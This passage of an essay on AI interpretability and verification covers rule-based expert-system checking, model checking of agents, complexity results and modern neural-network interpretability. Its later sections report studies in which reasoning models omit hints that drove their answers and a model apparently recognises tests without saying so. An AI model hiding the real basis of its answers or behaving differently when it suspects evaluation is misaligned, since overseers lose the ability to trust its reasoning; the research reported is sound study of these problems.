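Doctors knew that something was wrong with the rule because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have taken away the care that was keeping them alive.

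The neural network had probably learned the same false lesson, but nobody could look inside it to check. The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem once they knew about it, but they were more worried about similar problems that no readable rule had exposed. They decided the network was too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

Here readable parts let people find a dangerous error that ordinary accuracy tests would have missed, since the rule made correct predictions about past patients. A trace would not have been enough, because each prediction would have followed correctly from the rule. Readers also had to know enough to recognize the error. Everyone involved could see that the asthma rule was suspicious, but they might have missed a false rule about an obscure blood test.

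Caruana and colleagues later returned to pneumonia with a newer kind of model that graphs the effect of each factor. It was about as accurate as the best opaque methods they compared it with. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, along with similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The model's accuracy supports Rudin's argument about data that comes in meaningful columns.

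### Experiments on readers

The asthma rule was a single line, and specialists were looking for problems. Researchers need experiments with people to find out how well readable models are understood in general. The team that revived Michie's ultra-strong criterion, which requires a machine to teach people what it has learned, ran two in 2016.

In one, 78 cognitive science students studied four short logic programs about family relations and answered seven questions about each. All of them had taken a course in logic programming. Some saw ordinary names and others saw meaningless ones, as in this part of the definition of a grandfather:

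```
p(X, Y)  if  father(X, Z) and mother(Z, Y)
p(X, Y)  if  q1(X, Z) and q2(Z, Y)
```

The programs were easier to understand with ordinary names, as the critics of readable-looking symbols would expect. But in a pilot test with 16 computer science students who had a stronger background in logic, most worked out what the programs meant even when the names were meaningless. This is some support for the idea that people can recover the names from a program's structure, at least when it has only a few rules about something as familiar as a family.

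Short programs weren't always easy to understand, either. The students had the most trouble with the definition of an ancestor, which is short but refers to itself: an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor. Only 32 of the 78 worked out what it meant. The researchers also tried adding a named intermediate step for "parent", which shortens some of the other definitions. This didn't help in general, and there was only weak evidence that it helped even where it should have helped most.

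The other experiment tested whether a learned program could help people do something they couldn't do alone. The researchers disguised the grandparent relation as a fact about invented chemicals, so students couldn't rely on their knowledge of families. Of 22 students who saw only examples, one worked out the right rules. The other 21 averaged 1.8 out of 7 on a test. They then saw rules a program had learned from the same examples, and their average on a similar test rose to 5.2.

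Practice may explain some of this improvement but not most of it, because another 21 students, who saw the rules without trying the problem first, averaged 4.3. These students could use the rules to predict results for new cases, which is the most demanding of the three senses of transparency. But they had a good background in logic and only a handful of rules to learn. The 2025 experiment on circuit faults found no such benefit.

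Predicting what a model will do is also different from noticing when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants saw details of New York flats and a model's estimates of their prices, then made their own estimates. The model used either two or eight features of each flat. Some participants saw how it weighted each feature, while others saw only the inputs and the estimate.

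People who saw a clear model with two features were better at predicting its estimates, but they didn't follow its advice more closely than other people did. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual flat, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms, people who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting the mistake. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

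The people pricing flats online weren't property experts and had to judge one case after another, whereas the doctors who saw the asthma rule knew the subject and were judging the model itself. A hospital might therefore benefit more from having specialists examine a model's rules before anyone uses it than from showing those rules to a busy doctor with every recommendation.

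## What was proved about symbolic systems, and what proof costs

It takes only a few lines to prove that the drug program never recommends drug A to a patient with high creatinine, but the program has only three rules. Most early work on verifying expert systems aimed only to find rules that contradicted each other and situations that no rule covered.

### Looking for conflicts and gaps

Suppose doctors can enter kidney disease directly, as well as letting the drug program infer it from high creatinine. The program then has three yes-or-no inputs, which can combine in eight ways:

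```
Gram-negative   Kidney disease or       Number of     Conclusion about
infection       high creatinine         situations    drug A
yes             no                      1             called for
yes             yes                     3             called for and forbidden
no              yes                     3             forbidden
no              no                      1             none
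```

A program that checked this table would report three conflicts and one gap. None of these is necessarily a mistake, because the drug program already handles the conflicts by withholding the drug, and a patient with none of the three conditions may not need it. Someone who knows medicine should still review each case, but this soon becomes impossible without help, since a table with thirty inputs would cover more than a billion situations.

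Motoi Suwa, Carlisle Scott and Edward Shortliffe described the first known checker of this kind in 1982. They built it for ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on chemotherapy. Their *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* explains that the checker kept its tables small by grouping rules that set the same value in the same context, such as the dose of one drug in one combination of drugs.

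One of their examples also has eight situations, because the dose depends on whether the patient's blood counts are good enough, whether this is the first cycle of treatment, and whether it is the first cycle after significant radiation. Two rules gave different doses in one situation and the same dose in another, and two more situations had no rule. The checker wrote out each missing rule in English and left the dose blank for a specialist to fill in.

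Duplicate rules may be harmless in ONCOCIN, which stops at the first rule that succeeds. They would be more serious in a system with certainty factors, like MYCIN, which would count the same evidence twice. Missing rules can also be harmless, because a checker without medical knowledge will report gaps for cases that don't arise in practice, such as pregnant men.

While the team was building ONCOCIN, the checker suggested rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts, which usually arose because someone had assigned a rule to the wrong context. The specialists found its tables much easier to understand than a list of rules.

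Many early checkers compared rules only in pairs. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a review for NASA, shows what this can miss. Four rules from one of its examples are enough:

```
P or Q   →  A
Q or R   →  B
A        →  D
B        →  not D
```

If Q is true, the program concludes both D and not D. A checker that compares rules only in pairs misses this conflict, because the last two rules have different conditions, A and B. To find it, a checker has to follow the chains of rules back to Q.

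Later checkers did this, but the number of paths can grow quickly as chains of rules get longer. If every rule has three conditions and each condition depends on another rule, chains of four rules give 81 paths and chains of twenty give about 3.5 billion.

### Errors in finished systems

COVER, one of these later checkers, also followed chains. Its developers ran it on several expert systems that other people had built. Preece, in *Building the Right System Right*, gives the results for four of them, where size is the number of rules or similar items:

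```
System      Purpose                       Size   Redundant  Conflicts  Circular  Gaps
MMU-FDIR    faults in a jet backpack       170      10         –          –        –
TAPES       choosing a product             230       5         4          –       16
DISPLAN     planning patients' care        405       5        40          4       17
DMS1        faults in telephone equipment 1060       7        10          –        –
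```

The developers had tested these systems, judged the results satisfactory and delivered them. Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, give examples of errors the tests had missed. MMU-FDIR was a demonstration system for diagnosing faults in the backpack that NASA astronauts used to fly outside the shuttle. One rule was supposed to detect that the backpack's automatic stabilizer had failed to correct a roll. But it applied only when the stabilizer was off and its gyroscope was on, a combination that could never occur, so it could never report the failure. The rule should have required the stabilizer to be on.

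The DISPLAN program helped Britain's health service plan patients' care. Under one rule, a homeless patient would not be going home. Under another, every question about the home was irrelevant for homeless patients. Those questions included "going home", so the program gave it two incompatible answers. Each rule sounds sensible, and a person could easily read both without noticing the conflict.

Some of COVER's other warnings were false alarms. For example, it reported that DMS1 had no rule for a fuse that had not blown but had been replaced. Nobody had written one because the program would never ask about replacing a working fuse.

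The time COVER needed depended more on how the rules formed chains than on how many rules there were. Following every chain took hours for DMS1 but was still feasible, because the chains in all these systems were short. Preece and Shinghal suspected that most expert systems also had short chains.

Less is known about how many errors checkers missed. Preece found only five studies of how well the available methods worked. In one, researchers at the University of Minnesota planted faults in a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing at different stages of its development. A checker found 19 to 38 per cent of the faults, depending on the stage, while tests of the system's intended functions found 62 to 92 per cent. But this checker compared only pairs of rules, and the system was small enough to test completely, which is rarely possible in industry.

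These checks are useful, but they establish much less than a proof of safety would. The drug program would pass most of them even if Rule 2 forbade the wrong drug.

### Why people proved so little

Rushby found little earlier work on proving properties of AI software. He named one exception, a proposal, given without details, to reason about control systems in a special logic. Ten years later, Preece reported that there were many languages for writing formal specifications of expert systems, but few documented cases of people using proof to show that a system met its users' requirements. He knew of no data on how effective such proofs were.

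So people could have proved how expert systems would behave, but mostly didn't. This weakens the claim that AI lost verifiability when it abandoned logic, at least if verifiability means that people actually had proofs. The lack of proofs doesn't show that they were impossible. Rushby quotes the researchers Green and Keyes on a vicious circle: nobody required verification because nobody knew how to do it, and nobody knew how because nobody had done it.

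The most basic obstacle to proof was that most expert systems had no formal specification. Their builders wanted them to perform as well as a specialist, but nobody could state precisely what that meant. The builders relied instead on tests, often very few of them. An evaluation of MYCIN used ten cases. Experts judged 65 per cent of its recommendations correct, a higher share than for any of the nine people who took the same test. Rushby pointed out that ten cases can show that a system is capable of expert performance, but not how often it fails badly.

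Before Digital used XCON to configure computers, human experts reviewed its results on 50 orders, many of them trivial. A year later, a person was still checking its configurations and changing 40 to 50 per cent of them. Part of the problem was that the experts disagreed about what a correct configuration was.

Another obstacle was the way people built these systems. Rushby quotes David Parnas, a software engineer who had argued in 1985 that nobody could trust the software for the US missile-defence programme known as Star Wars. Parnas objected to programs made by asking experts for their rules and adding a new rule whenever the old ones failed. He said that experts' rules are inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate, and that the resulting program is usually "poorly understood and hard to predict". McCarthy (1985) wrote in a letter that opponents of the missile programme had no basis in computer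 science for predicting its failure, but he was not defending rule-based programs.

Parnas's description fits XCON well. ONCOCIN is a partial exception, because its builders searched systematically for missing cases before they came up in treating patients. But they still needed a specialist to supply the missing rules.

A proof about a set of rules also assumes that the inference engine, the program that applies the rules, is sound, but Rushby noted that many engines were not. Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, normally omits a slow check on whether an expression contains itself. As a result, it can start from "every number is less than the next number" and conclude that some number is less than itself. Other engines chose between competing rules in ways that could depend on small details of the input, so similar cases could get very different answers.

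Even the word "consistent" could mislead. Take these two rules:

```
gram-negative                        →  give drug A
gram-negative and high creatinine    →  do not give drug A
```

In ordinary logic, they are consistent, because both are true if no patient has a gram-negative infection. But as instructions, they conflict as soon as Smith arrives. Rushby complained that none of the checkers he reviewed had an exact definition of what it checked for. Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) later developed a formal definition of consistency for expert systems. Preece and Shinghal rejected the complaint and defined each kind of error in first-order logic. But their definitions don't cover rules with certainty factors, so they would not have applied to MYCIN.

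Rushby thought the deeper problem was the rules themselves, which suited a machine that had to find answers quickly but were a poor form for people to examine. He described two systems for diagnosing faults in a satellite's power supply. People wrote the first system's 110 rules by hand. A checker found seven problems in them, and the system correctly diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated faults. For the second system, people described how the power supply worked, and a program generated 75 rules from that description. The checker found no problems in these rules, and the system correctly diagnosed all 14 faults. It also took half as long to develop.

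This is one small comparison, but it supports the lesson of XPLAIN, the program that generated advice about digitalis from a model of its effects. For critical applications, Rushby recommended abandoning rule-based systems that lack such a model. He accepted that for some subjects nobody has a good model, and thought systems for those subjects were not ready for serious use.

### Proving that a grocery bag won't break

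Rushby's most useful proposal was to separate how well a system should perform from how badly it may perform. One expert system planned how to load army equipment onto transport aircraft. The best plan is hard to define and harder to recognize, but engineers can state precisely that a plan must keep the aircraft balanced, even while crews are dropping tanks by parachute. A second program could check each plan, as a shield does, or someone could prove once that the system never produces an unbalanced one.

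To show how such a proof works, Rushby used three rules from a textbook program that packs groceries. A bag is full when it holds 6 large items, 12 medium items or 24 small ones, or an equivalent mixture. Large items weigh up to 4 pounds, and medium and small ones up to 2. A bag may break at 30 pounds. The proof has to show that an empty bag is safe and that no rule can turn a safe bag into an unsafe one:

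```
Empty bag       0 pounds                                     safe
Large items     only into a bag of large items:   6 × 4 = 24     safe
Medium items    only into a bag of medium items: 12 × 2 = 24     safe
Small items     into any bag that is not full:   15 × 2 = 30     not safe
```

A bag with 14 small items can weigh 28 pounds and still have room, so the third rule can add the item that breaks it. The failed proof shows which rule has to change. Testing might have missed this, because even a store with six products has about 8 × 10⁷⁷ possible sequences of up to 100 items.

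The proof that a dosing schedule stays below a safe limit uses the same method, which works for any program whose possible steps people can list. But the weights are assumptions, and a 5-pound jar would invalidate the result. For a program that classifies aircraft as friendly or hostile, Rushby suggested proving that it always classifies an aircraft as hostile if its weapons radar has locked on, whatever other information the program has. He mentioned a claim that British ships' radar in the Falklands War failed to classify Exocet missiles as hostile because it identified them as belonging to an ally, France, a mistake that a program can make while following its rules perfectly.

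John Fox favoured logic for medical software, but in a 1993 paper that MIRI quotes, he wrote that formal methods were difficult and slow, and perhaps practical only for fairly modest applications. He also distinguished closed systems, whose designers can know everything that might affect them, from open ones, whose surroundings nobody can monitor completely. He considered all real systems open to some extent. Corrupted data, user errors and incompatible versions of software can make a program fail even if it has been proved correct.

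MIRI also quotes Bowen and Hinchey, two advocates of formal methods, who wrote in 1995 that successful projects usually apply these methods only to critical parts. In one famous project, an IBM transaction-processing system, engineers used formal methods on only about a tenth of the software.

### Agents with explicit beliefs

From the 2000s on, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues produced some of the best proofs about symbolic AI. They dealt with the problem of open systems by limiting what they tried to prove. In the machines they study, one program, the *agent*, makes the high-level decisions. It stores its beliefs and goals as explicit symbols and uses them to choose among plans that people have written. Other software handles the cameras and steering and supplies the agent's beliefs.

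The team uses *model checking*, in which a tool explores every possible run of a program. Whenever the agent would receive sensor information, the tool tries every combination of beliefs the sensors could supply. If no run violates the specification, the agent meets it. The tool runs the agent's actual code instead of checking a simplified description that might differ from it.

Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, applied this method to vehicles that drive close together in a convoy. One of the properties they proved was, in essence:

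> A vehicle that never believes the leader has agreed to let it join never starts to join.

The proof doesn't show that the leader agreed. If a faulty radio reports a confirmation that the leader never sent, the vehicle can start to join and still meet the specification. The team verified the timing of manoeuvres with a separate method, because the agent's decisions alone don't determine how long a vehicle takes to move.

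*Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) does something similar for an agent with an ethical policy. The agent ranks its plans by which principles they would violate, and the team verified that it chooses the most ethical plan available according to its beliefs. Suppose an unmanned aircraft has a policy that harming people is worse than damaging property, and its engine fails. It can land in a field where it believes people are walking, or on a road where it believes there is only a parked car. The verified agent will choose the road. The proof holds even if someone is asleep in the car, because it only shows that the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs.

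This guarantee is narrow but useful. After a crash, investigators could rule out that the agent knowingly chose the worse plan, and focus on why it had a false belief. Nobody can currently rule this out for a large neural network that makes the whole decision.

The agents are small, though, and people write their plans by hand. The work of checking an agent also grows quickly with what it can perceive. Ten independent yes-or-no reports can combine in 1,024 ways, and three rounds of them in more than a billion. A model checker can often save work by treating different histories that lead to the same beliefs as one case, but engineers still have to limit what the agent can perceive.

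### Robots that must prove an action is permitted

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006), the logician and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord, with Arkoudas and Bello, sets a more ambitious goal. They want robots to take only permissible actions and to be able to prove that these actions are permissible, with proofs simple enough to explain in ordinary English. People would choose an ethical code and write it in a *deontic logic*, which has symbols for what an agent must do and may do.

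The paper's example is a hospital with two robots and two patients. One patient is on life support, and the other needs an expensive painkiller. Under a harsh code that puts resources first, one robot should end the life support and the other should delay the painkiller. The researchers wrote down several codes and used a theorem prover to derive their consequences. Under one code, they could prove that the robots would keep the first patient alive and relieve the second patient's pain.

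The prover established what the codes imply, but not which code is right or whether a real robot would recognize a patient in pain. The consequences of each action were also premises, so the proof that an action leads to a good outcome depends on a correct description of the hospital. Hospital managers would be able to find out what a code permits before they give it to a robot, and some codes permit things their authors would not have expected.

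Bringsjord's group has since used richer logics. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), Govindarajulu and Bringsjord formalized the principle that an action with a harmful side effect can be permissible if, among other conditions, the agent doesn't intend the harm and the good outweighs it. Stating this requires a logic that can express what agents believe and intend. Such a logic can capture much more of ethics than a list of yes-or-no rules, but it makes determining which actions are permitted harder for a robot.

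### What checking costs

In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can always determine whether a conclusion follows from premises in first-order logic. A program can search through all possible proofs in order, so it will eventually find a proof if the conclusion follows. If the conclusion doesn't follow, the search may go on forever, and there is no general way to tell during the search whether a proof will be found.

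This matters for any system that acts when it finds no prohibition. If the hospital wrote its rules in unrestricted first-order logic, the drug program might never finish looking for a reason to withhold drug A, and it would recommend the drug if it ran out of time. The three drug rules avoid this problem because they allow only a handful of conclusions about Smith, and the engine can derive them all. Bringsjord's proposal avoids the dangerous part of the problem by requiring a proof that an action is permitted, but a robot that can't find a proof may fail to help someone.

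Rules about a fixed set of yes-or-no statements are easier, because a program can always try every combination. But each new statement doubles the number of combinations. At a million combinations a second, thirty statements take about 18 minutes and sixty take more than 36,000 years. Nobody knows a method that is always fast, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. In practice, modern solvers often handle thousands of statements, because real problems tend to have structure that lets a solver rule out many combinations at once.

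Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used this kind of analysis to compare three types of model with yes-or-no inputs. A *decision diagram* is a flowchart that asks about one input at a time, and a decision tree is a simple case. A *linear model* gives each input a number of points and compares the total with a threshold. The third type is a neural network with several layers. The researchers asked how hard it is to answer four questions about a decision:

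| Question | Decision diagram | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these inputs settle the decision, whatever the others are? | fast | fast | hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles it? | hard | fast | harder still |
| How few inputs would have to change to reverse it? | fast | fast | hard |
| How many ways of filling in the remaining inputs give a yes? | fast | hard | hard |

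"Fast" means the time grows moderately with the size of the model. "Hard" means nobody knows a method that avoids explosive growth in the worst cases, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The first question is easy for a linear model. Suppose a score gives 3 points for high creatinine, 2 for age over 70 and 1 for diabetes, and rules out drug A at 3 points or more. We can check whether high creatinine is enough by assuming every other answer is no and adding up the points. The total is 3, so high creatinine is enough to rule out the drug. This shortcut doesn't work for a network with several layers, because changing an input may raise the value of one internal unit and lower that of another, and their combined effect depends on the other inputs.

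The last question is easier to answer for decision diagrams than for linear models. If a diagram has thirty yes-or-no inputs and reaches a decision after checking three, that path covers about 134 million combinations of the other inputs, and a program can count them all in one step. So neither diagrams nor linear models are easier to explain in every respect, but both are easier than networks. The researchers also found evidence that networks with few layers are easier to explain than deep ones.

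Ordinary logical rules don't always belong with the easy models, so this is weaker support for symbolic models than it seems. Suppose a hospital has a list of rules for when to give a drug, and each rule has several conditions, some of them negative, such as "not diabetic". Checking whether the list covers every possible patient is a standard hard problem, in the same class as the first question about neural networks. ONCOCIN's checker could look for missing rules only because each of its tables was small.

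Some restricted forms of rules are much easier to check. If every condition is positive and all combinations of inputs are possible, an engineer can find out whether any patient could cause a conflict by setting every input to yes and running the system once. Extra facts never remove a conclusion from such rules, so any possible conflict will appear. In Rushby's example, setting P, Q and R to true gives both D and not D. This test fails if some inputs exclude each other, such as "male" and "pregnant", because the run then describes an impossible patient. In that case, checking for conflicts is, in general, hard again.

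Engineers can also rewrite rules as a decision tree, which is easy to check, but the tree may be enormous. For example, suppose 15 rules each call for a drug when two particular findings occur together, with 30 different findings in all. A person could read these rules in a minute, but a decision tree that gives the same answers needs at least 32,768 branches. With 30 rules and 60 findings, it needs more than a billion. A decision diagram can avoid this growth by letting branches rejoin, but for some other sets of rules, even the smallest such diagram is huge.

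Decision trees can also give worse explanations than they appear to. Suppose a tree first asks whether a patient is over 65:

```
Over 65?
   yes:  High creatinine?   yes: forbid      no: allow
   no:   High creatinine?   yes: forbid      no:  Severe infection?   yes: allow   no: forbid
```

For a 40-year-old with high creatinine, the trace lists age and creatinine as reasons to forbid the drug, but high creatinine leads to the same answer at any age. In *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) showed that a path can be arbitrarily longer than the list of conditions needed to settle the decision. They examined trees that standard programs had learned from public datasets and found unnecessary conditions in most cases. They also gave a fast method for removing conditions until all that remain are necessary, although finding the shortest explanation can be hard.

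Whether formalism or size matters more depends on how large the system is. With three binary inputs, people can check any model, even a neural network, by trying all eight combinations. With sixty, checking can take a second or thousands of years, depending on the model's form. The speed comes from restricting that form, for example to testing one input at a time or adding up points, and writing a system in logic doesn't by itself impose such a restriction. Restricting the form can also make the model far larger or unable to express what people need.

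All these results describe worst cases. Although the general problem was intractable, COVER could check real expert systems because their chains were short. Similarly, the results for neural networks don't rule out a proof about a particular network, and some verification programs look for such proofs.

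## How far neural networks can be inspected and verified today

The parts of a neural network aren't labeled, so anyone inspecting one must first find out which parts have a clear meaning. Single neurons usually don't have one. In a language model, one neuron may respond to several unrelated subjects, and researchers think this happens partly because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

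### Features and circuits

The usual remedy is to train a second network to imitate parts of the first, with far more units but only a few of them active at once. Researchers call these units *features* and label each one by looking at the texts that activate it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, using a replacement network with 30 million features. It also uses *circuit tracing* to work out how strongly the active features influence each other and the answer.

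The model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Much simplified, the trace is:

```
"Dallas"                   →  Texas
"capital"                  →  say a capital
Texas and say a capital    →  say Austin
```

This trace describes the replacement model, so the team tested it on the original model. They suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". It therefore uses an intermediate step that represents the state, though the team also found a shortcut that skips it.

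The trace looks like the one for Smith in the drug program but leaves out much more. The replacement model never matches the original model exactly, so the researchers put the difference into "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copied the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, without explaining them. They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

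Grouping and labelling features used to take people a lot of time, but language models can now do much of it. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a model descriptions of the features and asked it to group them. It found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the whole description. Their method found a group of features in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, behind a trick that makes the model give harmful advice. This automation weakens the objection that naming billions of parts would take people too long. But it doesn't make the replacement more accurate, and the capitals test is easy to score because the correct intermediate step is already known.

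In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the numbers inside a language model in English instead of using a fixed list of features. One copy of the model turns the numbers into a paragraph, and another copy reconstructs the numbers from that paragraph. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed numbers are close to the real ones. The reconstructions capture 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the real numbers.

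This training doesn't require the paragraphs to be true, and they often aren't. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent test, found that in the paragraphs for Claude Opus 4.6, 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 24 per cent of claims about details were. The test also included two autoencoders trained on a smaller model, one starting from sensible descriptions and the other from deliberately false ones. The first recovered 70 per cent of the variation and the second 68 per cent, although 99.3 per cent of the second one's claims were implausible. This is another case of McDermott's renaming problem, because a sentence can carry information from one machine to another while meaning something false to a human reader.

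### Giving up on the whole, or starting again

Some researchers no longer expect to understand a whole model. Nanda (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to methods it could test on practical problems. A forum post, *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, quotes him as saying that full understanding "hasn’t really panned out" and that he sees no realistic way to get the robust guarantees some people want. He still thinks the work is useful for safety.

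Researchers at OpenAI tried training networks to be readable from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a network's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand was not zero. They trained these networks on Python code, in which a piece of text that opens with a single or double quotation mark has to close with the same kind. One network does it like this:

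1. One neuron becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the text, the network uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.
4. If the value is positive, it writes a double mark. If it is negative, it writes a single one.

The complete circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. The network still does the task almost perfectly if the researchers fix all parts outside the circuit at their average values, but does it badly if they remove the 12. Although this mechanism came from training, someone could check it nearly as easily as Rule 2 of the drug program.

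Across 20 simple tasks, the sparse networks' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predict code equally well. But the team needed about a day of work for each of the three circuits it studied in detail, and it had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse networks are also so inefficient to train and run that the team thinks they will probably never match the best models. More readable designs than ordinary matrices can therefore work, but ordinary matrices may be the most readable option that is practical at the largest sizes.

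Later work has tried to reduce the loss of ability in sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a hybrid by Drori that joins a sparse core to an ordinary output layer and recovers more of that ability. The paper's own aim is to explain individual weights without first choosing a task. A language model is given the contexts in which a weight matters and generates descriptions, and the highest-scoring one becomes the weight's label.

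### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Asked about Smith, a model might write that his creatinine is high, that this suggests kidney disease, and that drug A is therefore unsafe. The drug program could not get line 5 of its derivation without line 4. A language model's answer can likewise depend on the text it has written, because the model takes that text as input, but the answer can also come straight from the question, through calculations that never appear in the text.

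Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. One common test adds a hint to the question. For example, a model might recommend drug B for a patient but switch to drug A when told that the senior doctor prefers A. The doctor's preference evidently changed the answer, so if the written reasoning discusses only the bacteria, it omits the deciding reason, and a reader would have no way to tell.

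*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) collects results from several such tests. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, reasoning models mentioned using a hint in only 1 to 20 per cent of the cases where they had used one. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open models and found faithfulness rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Training method predicted a model's rate better than model size did. In another experiment, training that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without reducing accuracy. A plausible explanation is that a model trained this way gets the same reward whether or not its text gives the real reason for its answer.

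These percentages are not precise measurements, partly because they depend on the program that judges whether a text acknowledges the hint (*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, 2026). Hint tests also select cases where the model has something to leave out, so they don't show that the text is useless in a long calculation, where the model may need its earlier steps to reach the answer.

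Another test changes a written step and measures whether the answer becomes less likely. This is closer to removing line 4 from the drug program's derivation. In one such experiment, steps stopped influencing the answer about 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the text. Any step after that point could be wrong without affecting the answer, whereas a proof checker rejects a derivation if any step is wrong.

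Researchers can also compare a model's written reasoning with what they find inside the model. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces circuits for selected parts of the reasoning and looks for mismatches. Errors in the replacement network also affect this comparison, so a mismatch could mean that the trace is wrong and the written reasoning is right.

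Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined it with their autoencoders. The autoencoders' paragraphs sometimes indicated that the model was treating a conversation as a test when its written output didn't mention this. Nobody can check such a claim directly, but these indications appeared more often in tests than in real conversations, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if they were accurate.

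*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, presents evidence that only a small part of what a model processes is in a form it can readily put into words. If so, even perfectly faithful written reasoning would leave out most of the processing.

### Predicting and correcting behaviour

The best test of an explanation is whether it predicts something new. One of the sparse networks had to close a Python list with one square bracket, or two if the list was inside another list. Gao and colleagues found that the network averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, rather than counting them. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 in 10 symbols, but only 0.02 in 100. The researchers therefore predicted that the network would close long nested lists with only one bracket, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar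 ability made the same mistake.

Like the rule about asthma and pneumonia, this mechanism revealed an error that accuracy on familiar examples had hidden. But it was found in a small network whose task had only two possible answers.

Interpretability has also helped people correct a much larger model. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English question in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's paragraphs repeatedly described the user as someone whose first language was not English. These descriptions led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The method helped explain a behaviour the researchers already knew about, but did not predict it. In a separate test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and agents with an autoencoder found the cause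 more often than those without.

Deliberately changing a model's behaviour is less reliable. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a line with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the autoencoder's paragraph, converted the new paragraph back into numbers and used the difference to alter the model's state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether adjusting it will change the model's behaviour.

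An explanation should also hold when the prompt is reworded. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested this on small models from five families. In one example, the most active features for a request about growing a culture in a laboratory concerned pathogens, but after a slight rewording the most active features concerned workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on the features would have blocked the first request and allowed the second.

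The researchers compared the 20 most active features before and after each change. When a language model rewrote the whole sentence, the average overlap was equivalent to keeping 5 to 14 of the 20, depending on the model tested and the kind of replacement. Some of this difference may come from the tested models rather than the features. GPT-2, the oldest of them, changed its prediction of the next word in 21 per cent of cases when the researchers replaced a single word with a synonym.

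### How a verifier bounds a network

A neural network verifier tries to prove that a network has some property for every input in a given range. Such a proof is about the network itself, unlike Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which shows nothing about the network that produced it. Verification doesn't require knowing what any neuron means.

Suppose a tiny network decides whether to recommend drug A from a patient's creatinine level c, in milligrams per decilitre:

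```
Neuron 1    a = max(0, c − 2)
Neuron 2    b = max(0, 4 − c)
Score       a + b                 recommend drug A if the score is above 3
```

Each neuron replaces a negative result with zero, as most neurons in such networks do. The specification is that the network must never recommend drug A when c is between 2 and 4. Nobody can test every value in that range, so the verifier passes the whole range through the network at once:

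1. If c is between 2 and 4, then a is between 0 and 2, and so is b.
2. The score is therefore at most 2 + 2 = 4. This is above 3, so the verifier has not proved anything yet.
3. It splits the range in half. When c is between 2 and 3, a is at most 1 and b is at most 2. When c is between 3 and 4, a is at most 2 and b is at most 1.
4. The score is at most 3 in both halves, so the network never recommends the drug.

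The first bound was too high because a reaches 2 only when c is 4 and b reaches 2 only when c is 2, so they can't both be 2 at once. A better verifier tracks this connection by writing c as 3 + e, where e ranges from −1 to 1. Then a is 1 + e, b is 1 − e, and the score is exactly 2. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains the general version, which represents a set of values as a centre plus movements in certain directions.

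This works perfectly here because neither neuron's sum is ever negative within the range. When a sum can be either positive or negative, the verifier has to use a looser bound or check the two cases separately. Fifty such neurons can give more than a quadrillion combinations, which is why the worst cases are so hard to verify.

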